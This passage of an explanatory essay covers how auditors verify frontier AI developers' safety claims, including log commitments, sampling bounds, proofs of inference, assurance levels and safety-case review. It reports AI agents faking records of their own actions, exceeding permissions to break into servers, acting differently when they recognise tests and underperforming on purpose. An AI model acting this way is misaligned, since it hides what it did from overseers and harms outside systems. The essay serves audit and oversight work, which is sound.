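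A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bill, so the auditor has to rely on internal records from separate teams, such as the network team's connection logs and the finance department's electricity bills. These records are weaker evidence than a cloud bill, but they would all be wrong in the same way only if several teams made the same mistake or cooperated.

The developer should also commit to a fixed version of its records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. It can calculate a hash of every log and give the auditor one combined hash for the whole register, which is called a cryptographic commitment. The auditor then picks the sample at random. If someone edits a log or writes a missing one after the draw, its hash won't match the commitment.

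A commitment proves only that a record hasn't changed since the developer made the commitment. A hash calculated the morning after the Hugging Face attack would have matched the records that some agents had already faked, so the auditor still has to compare the log with network records.

### Timing, interviews and computing power

A developer that knows when a test will happen can prepare for it, if only by asking its best staff to work that night. Suppose a monitor is switched off on nine nights of a 92-night quarter. An auditor who plants an unauthorised action on one announced night will probably find the monitor working. If they plant one on each of ten unannounced nights chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the nine bad nights is about two in three. The auditor and the developer can agree on the rules for these tests in advance without agreeing on the dates. A few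 employees must know about a test to avoid an emergency response, but they shouldn't be the ones who review alerts.

Interviews work better if the auditor speaks to people separately and in quick succession, before they can compare notes. The auditor should ask each person the same factual questions, such as who was on duty on 15 August and what happened to the alerts, before showing them any documents, because an engineer who has just read the official procedure may describe that instead of what happened. The auditor can then compare the answers with one another and with the logs. Small differences are normal because people forget. If the night shift says nobody opened alerts at weekends but the log records a review every Sunday, the auditor should find out which account made the entries and whether a person was using it.

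Checking how much computing power was used can reveal large omissions. Suppose a sample of the developer's runs used an average of half a chip-hour each (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The 1 million runs should then have used about 500,000 chip-hours. If the machines reserved for agents recorded 620,000, the extra 120,000 could cover another 240,000 average runs.

The average is only an estimate, though. If it could be wrong by 10%, the expected total could be wrong by 50,000 chip-hours. The gap of 120,000 would still need an explanation, but 10,000 missing runs would have used only 5,000 chip-hours, well within that margin of error. This check is therefore much better at finding an undeclared training run than a few thousand missing agent runs.

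Sensors that measure a data centre's power use have a similar limitation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the information they provide about the centre's activity as noisy and coarse. It adds that this can be an advantage between rival countries, because such measurements reveal fewer commercial secrets. It also says the measurements can be more robust than reports from hardware the developer controls.

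### Auditing a company that can adapt

Researchers have worked out how much a company can hide from an audit by changing its behaviour in response. Most of the results concern simple yes-or-no models and fairness between two groups. They show which features of an audit make manipulation harder, though they don't transfer directly to a frontier model.

In one example from Godinot and colleagues, an auditor tests a model on 400 cases, 200 from each group. Suppose the model approves loans, the rules allow a gap of up to ten percentage points between the groups' approval rates, and the true gap is 11. The company can pass by changing two answers, because one percentage point of 200 cases is two cases.

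The auditor can include some cases whose true answers they already know, for example from an ordinary customer account. If the company can't recognise these cases, each has a 2 in 400 chance of being one it altered. With 20 such cases, the chance of catching the company is about 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. As in the search for missing logs, the chance is low because the auditor is looking for something rare.

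Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test inside a much larger one. The company might have to answer 40,000 cases, of which the auditor needs only 400. The auditor retrieves those 400 answers with a cryptographic method called private information retrieval, which hides the selection from the company. A related method lets the auditor check that the company hasn't changed its answers in the meantime. To be confident of passing, a cheating company would have to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. The company must cooperate with the method, so a regulator could impose it more easily than an invited auditor could.

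Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, study a company that passes the audit honestly and then replaces the model. The new model gives the same answers in every case the auditor checked but may give different answers in any other case. They calculate that the company can widen the gap between the groups by at least (N − B)/s. Here N is the number of cases whose answers the company could usefully change, B is the number the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group.

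Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and the lender approves half of each. It could widen the gap in approval rates by rejecting the 500 people approved in one group and approving the 500 rejected in the other, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 400 of those cases, the lender can still change the other 600 and widen the gap by 60 percentage points. If the auditor checks 800, the lender can widen it by 20.

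This is a worst case, since it assumes the company can build any model it likes. When Verma and colleagues tested two common types of model, the gaps were smaller than the formula allows, but larger audits still didn't eliminate them. An auditor can't check every possible prompt for a model that accepts any text, so a long list of test questions can't by itself prevent a later switch.

Continued testing helps more. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls one-time audits inherently limited, because the company can change its model afterwards. It also finds that an auditor's knowledge of the correct answers can make manipulation harder, but that a company can exploit knowledge that is public. An auditor should therefore keep some questions private, send new ones through customer accounts after the report appears, and compare the hash of the model in use with that of the audited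 model. Brundage and colleagues similarly want automated monitoring of a product's behaviour and settings between full audits.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in real work, even if nobody at the company has tampered with anything. It may detect the test from an obviously invented server name or a task that resembles a published benchmark. The Hugging Face attack makes it reasonable to worry that a capable agent will detect when someone is assessing it.

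The auditor can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. They can take a logged September run, restore its instructions, files and tools, replace outside systems with convincing copies, and add an opportunity for the agent to exceed its permissions. If agents exceed their permissions much more often in the September logs than in comparable tests, the tests probably understate how often this happens in real work.

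A model's reasoning text can provide further evidence of whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 test runs the model writes that it may be in a test, and that agents try to exceed their permissions in 14 runs, all among the other 700. If recognising the test made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.7¹⁴, or less than 1%. The auditor should first check that the two groups of runs involved similar tasks, since the model may simply have been suspicious of the easiest ones. If the tasks were similar, the auditor should distrust the overall rate of 1.4% and look instead at the 2% rate in the runs without such remarks.

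A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. With white-box access, an auditor can look for internal activity that distinguishes tests from real work, weaken it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, recognition probably affected the original results. Unchanged behaviour doesn't rule this out, because the auditor may have found the wrong internal activity. Records of real use are therefore valuable even when an auditor can run any test they like.

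### What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

Some methods let a developer prove which model produced a reply without giving the auditor the model's weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. With each reply, it then provides a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that lets the auditor check that the reply was computed correctly from the committed weights without revealing them.

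Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the company's measurements. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a powerful AI chip, can then prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

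That takes a lot of computation, but much less than before. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for an earlier system, VerInf, to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve can't yet prove agent runs of 50,000 tokens, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. If it could, proving 299 such runs at its current speed would take one chip about 38 hours.

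*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove longer texts from smaller models. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one chip, and 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

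Developers can use much less computing time if the checker accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only the parts that the checker picks at random. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof by an older method. As with the sample of 299 runs, the checker could miss a small change in a part it did not pick.

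With secure hardware, the chip runs the model in an encrypted area and signs a statement identifying the software and model it loaded. The checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and according to *AViD Workshop 2026* such chips usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In May, the technology was generally impractical for the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

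| Method | What a valid result shows | Largest test described here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment with random openings | The parts opened match the record the provider committed to | 7 billion parameters; 5.8 milliseconds to commit | Errors in parts nobody opened |
| Sable | The committed model produced the whole reply | 32 billion parameters; 41 to 50 times the normal running time | Secrecy of the weights |
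| FlashProve | The reply fits the committed model | 400 billion parameters; about 72 to 94 times the normal chip time | Long runs and random choice of words |
| Secure hardware | A genuine chip loaded the stated software and model | No comparable cost figure; impractical for the largest models in May 2026 | Physical attacks and the manufacturer's honesty |

Both FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so the audited model again differs from the one in use. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way, none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A developer that wanted proofs of its real service would have to run the whole-number version for its customers. Solberg found that doing this lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score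 on a broad test of knowledge from 83.2% to 81.8%.

Proofs also differ in how much they check. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of a reply, though it can check all of them against a looser standard. It also accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Sable proves that the reply is complete, but Solberg warns that the checker must see the full text the model received, including any standing instructions from the developer. Otherwise, the developer could instruct the model to behave especially carefully during the audit.

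Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a method on models of up to 13 billion parameters. On the largest model, the method took 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens to prove the parts of the calculation it covers. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest assurance levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible.

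Even a perfect proof that a calculation took place would not show that the result was safe. Suppose one of the invented developer's agents wrote the commands that broke into another company's server. A valid proof would confirm that the committed model wrote them, but not whether the task's permissions allowed the connection, whether the monitor raised an alert or whether anyone read it. The developer could also supply valid proofs for 990,000 runs and never mention the other 10,000. The auditor would need the cloud provider's records to notice the gap.

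## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Even genuine and complete records rarely prove a safety claim beyond doubt, so an auditor has to decide how firmly to state a conclusion. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the conclusion justifies.

Accountants offer two grades of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't make sense, then report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, they test the records in more depth and give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly stated. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power also use "reasonable assurance" for the higher degree of confidence.

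Suppose a developer says that its staff review every alert within 24 hours. An auditor who has only read the policy and interviewed a manager might say they saw no sign that staff break this rule. An auditor who has tested a large sample of alerts might say that staff follow it in all material respects. A reader who confuses the two statements could wrongly assume that the first auditor checked the alert records.

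### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI audits. Each adds to the access of the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor might say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; reasoning text; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests produced no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
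| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure this time |
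| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undeclared training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; unannounced visits by several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way round the checks | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

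Suppose the developer switches its monitor off at weekends. An AAL-1 auditor would probably read the monitoring policy, ask senior staff about it and miss the problem. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the policy with interviews and a sample of records, and could find the gap if the sample included a weekend. But if managers had invented the weekend entries, that auditor might well accept them as real, because the two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for checking a company or government determined to cheat, for example under a future agreement between the United States and China.

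Assurance levels measure confidence in a finding, whether the finding is good or bad. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A lower level may be enough where a mistaken audit would do little harm. A company choosing a model to summarise meetings could reasonably accept AAL-1, but a power company should want more before letting agents run unattended on its network.

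### Progress since January 2026

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

One obstacle was that an evaluator usually had to either show the developer its test questions or receive the developer's weights. By January, researchers had avoided this only with small models that were not in production. On 27 August, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind test of a proprietary frontier-class model.

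Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the AI auditing institute where Brundage works, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using software written by OpenMined, a non-profit. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the replies. OpenMined had tried a similar test with Anthropic and the British institute in 2024, but only on public material, including the old model GPT-2.

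MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the parties approved the code before the encrypted weights and questions entered a secure area of Google's machines. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the replies in its test. This is progress because a developer can't prepare a model for questions it has never seen. But a sceptic still has to trust the secure hardware, and the test gives no evidence about Google's other models.

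ITPro reports that OpenAI now offers source code and training data to some embedded evaluators. This access goes beyond AAL-2 in places, but AAL-3 requires several years of work, the authority to examine anything, and payment by someone other than the audited company. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is too short and too narrow to qualify, and Accenture's work at Anthropic does not meet the payment requirement. As of December 2026, no publicly known arrangement meets AAL-3.

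### How to judge a safety case

At AAL-2 and above, the auditor also checks the claim and evidence in the developer's safety case, and the argument that connects them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the use of safety cases in other fields, including healthcare and high-rise building safety. The owner of a safety case should keep it up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are facts that would invalidate the argument.

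Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. Six outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). As they describe it, the case works like this:

1. The claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.
2. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation.
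3. The model lacks at least one of these abilities, according to tests on simpler stand-in tasks.

If steps 2 and 3 are true, the claim follows. The reviewers put much of their effort into step 2, which depends on the premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

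They also looked for counter-examples, such as large failures that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, bad code at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

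CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the $1 billion at which the reviewers start to count a financial loss as severe harm. They used their own definition because DeepMind had not given one. Both failures were accidents, but the premise as the reviewers quote it covers anything people might do, so one faulty update is enough to disprove it. If DeepMind replied that it meant only deliberate sabotage, it would have to narrow the premise and then show that ordinary supervision stops saboteurs.

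The reviewers had trouble working out what the case covered. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It had no expiry date, even though developers are likely to train models to be more aware of their situation, since that makes them more useful. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model. They still found the case unusually explicit and praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests. Their review took about four person-months and had little input from DeepMind, so some of the documents they couldn't find may exist.

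*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a case that builds on an earlier one from DeepMind but relies less on what the model can't do and more on the controls around it. The case includes a table of its own defeaters, one of which is that two claims about the model's inability depend on the same kind of stand-in test. Two independent tests that each had a 10% chance of wrongly showing that an ability was missing would both be wrong only 1% of the time, but a shared flaw could raise that to 10%.

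An open defeater shows where a case needs more evidence or a better argument, and doesn't necessarily mean that the case fails. Some defeaters may stay open, such as the possibility in the table that working with agents will change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, which the case's drafters don't think more evidence can resolve. For each open defeater, the reviewer should ask whether the decision to use the model would change if the defeater were true. If it would, someone with authority has to either accept that risk explicitly or wait.

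### What 3,000 clean runs show about 1 million

Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 of the invented developer's 1 million agent runs at random, reviews each one and finds no violations. A violation here is an unauthorised action on an outside system that staff missed or reviewed too late.

If a share *p* of all runs contains a violation, the chance that 3,000 random runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 random runs can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of runs with a violation, which is 1,000 runs in a million. The auditor can't tell from this sample whether a million runs contain no violations or several hundred.

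Reviewers also miss some violations. If they catch only 80% of them, the upper bound on the share of runs with a violation rises from 0.1% to 0.125% (0.1% ÷ 0.8), so up to 1,250 runs in a million could contain one.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The register lists every run, and each run had the same chance of selection. If the auditor reviewed 3,000 runs from a single night, the result would mainly describe that night.
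- The logs are genuine. A run with a faked log would look clean however carefully somebody read it.
- The 80% rate applies to real violations. Auditors usually estimate it by planting violations, and real ones may be harder to spot. If the true rate were 50%, the bound would be 2,000 runs.
- The auditor fixed the sample size and the definition of a violation before looking at any results.

A single violation in the sample would refute the developer's claim. If the reviewers made no errors, it would also raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, or nearly 1,600 runs.

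Whether a bound of 1,250 is good enough depends on how much harm a violation could cause. It might be acceptable if the typical violation is a harmless request to a public website, but a single break-in can be serious. The auditor can improve on the sample by using software to compare every connection in the network logs with the permissions for that run, and having people review the mismatches. This checks all 1 million runs for one kind of violation. The random sample then helps the auditor estimate how many violations the software misses, such as an agent misusing a connection it was allowed to make.

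### Which conclusions each route can support

How an auditor gets access limits the conclusions that even careful work can support. The table applies to competent auditors with the kinds of access each route provided or promised in 2026.

| Route | A promise was broken | A practice exists | A capability is present | A capability is absent | No material deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public products and outside evidence | Sometimes, if the breach leaves public traces | Rarely | Yes, in public models | Only weakly | No |
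| Voluntary review | Yes, if the developer shares the relevant records | Yes, in the areas it opens | Yes | Within the tests and time allowed | No |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, and over a longer period | Yes, including in unreleased models | Somewhat more strongly, for the models examined | No, under the current terms |
| Contract | Yes, for the service bought | Yes, for that service | Yes, in the product | Within the tests the contract allows | No |
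| Compelled documents and testimony | Yes; often the best route | Yes, for the period the records cover | Yes, if the company's own tests found it | Only as far as the company tested for it | No, though lying carries penalties |
| Compelled model access | Yes, if the promise concerned the model | Only with records as well | Yes | Fairly strongly, with further training and enough time | No |

A broken promise is the easiest of these to establish. One message showing that a monitor was off for a weekend can disprove a claim of continuous monitoring, even if the auditor saw nothing else. To show that a practice exists, the auditor needs evidence from enough ordinary days to rule out the possibility that the developer followed it only for the audit.

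One success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure may have many causes. The evaluators may have prompted the model badly, given it too little time or left out a tool it needed. The model may also have performed poorly on purpose. If a model fails to break into a test server in all of 100 independent attempts, the same calculation as for the agent runs shows that its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. An attacker might also have a better method than the evaluators did.

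An auditor who finds that a model lacks a dangerous capability can make that finding more convincing by trying hard to disprove it, for example by removing the model's safeguards, training it on similar tasks and giving it better tools. If the model still fails at the easy early steps of an attack, it probably can't complete the whole attack. If it fails only at the last step, the auditor should conclude little about next month's version.

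When a model was tested also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A clean result from the final version doesn't show that earlier versions behaved well inside the company.

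The absence of deception is harder still to prove, because the auditor has to rule out secrets they have no particular reason to look for. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. This takes minutes and leaves almost no trace, but it could make every finding about the public product's safeguards irrelevant. For such cases, they propose combining technical records of computing power with rewards for whistleblowers. Until auditors have reliable methods of this kind, they can report that they found no deception but shouldn't claim to have ruled it out.

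### When a conclusion expires

A conclusion about a past period doesn't become outdated when the developer releases a new model. If no agent escaped between July and September, that will still be true in March. The auditor has to withdraw the conclusion only if new evidence undermines it, such as the discovery that a batch of logs was missing. But a conclusion about what a model can do, or how well a monitor works, can become outdated because the system keeps changing.

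| Change or discovery | Conclusion that the auditor should withdraw or recheck |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further or replaces it | What the model can and can't do |
| It adds a tool or changes the standing instructions or filters | How the product behaves in use |
| It changes the alert threshold or opens a new route out of the network | How many unauthorised actions the monitor catches |
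| It cuts or reorganises the team that reviews alerts | Whether staff review alerts on time |
| Someone finds a new way round the safeguards | How well they resist attack, even if the model is the same |
| Someone finds false or missing logs | The finding about the 1 million runs |

Gomez and colleagues find that assurance about models goes out of date fastest, because the models and the methods of attacking them change quickly. Assurance about access controls and monitoring lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. They cite figures from 2024 showing that major releases were about 110 days apart. At that pace, a year-old test of a model could be three releases out of date while the company's board still followed the same procedures.

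Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, settings and uses it covers, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. A sensible contract would list some changes that do, and require the developer to tell the auditor before making any of them. It should also set an expiry date for the certificate, in case nobody notices a gradual change.

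### How to report what nobody could check

Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should describe its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. It should also list and explain any exclusions. METR (2025), for instance, wrote that its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests didn't attempt a complete assessment of the model's capabilities. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the assessment around confirming or refuting particular safety claims, which makes it easier to see which claims remain untested.

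For the 1 million runs, the auditor might write:

> We reviewed 3,000 runs drawn at random from the developer's register, which we had matched to its cloud provider's records, and found no violations. Our reviewers caught about 80% of the violations we planted to test them. If they would catch real violations at the same rate, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1,250 per million runs. We cannot confirm that there were no violations. We asked 40 owners of outside systems for their logs, and 15 did not reply.

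This would disappoint a developer that hoped to advertise a perfect record, but it is better for readers than "we found no evidence of a violation", which an auditor could truthfully write after reviewing only three runs.

The report should also give the reason for each gap, because different reasons justify different degrees of suspicion. The auditor may have run out of time, the developer may have refused a request or deleted the records, or a test may have been inconclusive. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason.

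Confidentiality may prevent the auditor from describing a gap in detail. METR stated at the start of its four-company report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An auditor can usually say more without revealing a secret, for example that the developer withheld two of 14 requested documents, both about the monitor.

### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

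A weak audit can do harm if it reassures people more than it should. A buyer may skip its own tests, or a legislator may decide that the industry no longer needs a law. Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Apollo Research itself warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers pay little attention to their findings.

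Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a bad monitor. A weak audit passes all 80 developers with good monitors, but also 15 of the 20 with bad ones. About 16% of the developers that pass have a bad monitor, compared with 20% of the whole group. The audit has identified five bad monitors, and a pass is slight evidence that a developer's monitor is good. A buyer who treats a pass as proof of safety may be worse off than with no audit.

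The damage in this example comes from what people believe about the audit, which suggests that auditors should keep auditing but fix the wording, and that buyers should read it. Brundage and colleagues regard even AAL-1 as meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment, though they acknowledge it wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. The voluntary reviews of 2025 and 2026 support this view. METR's investigators had narrow terms and only six days at OpenAI, yet they discovered that agents had faked records of their own actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements as valuable and voluntary, even though they fall short of Altman's promise.

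The objection is much stronger when passing an audit brings a legal reward. Brundage and colleagues warn that broadly protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. A developer could then choose the least demanding auditor, and people harmed by its model would lose the chance to obtain its records by suing. A legislature that wants to reward audits should first require a level of assurance that matches the protection it offers. AAL-1 is too low for protection from liability.
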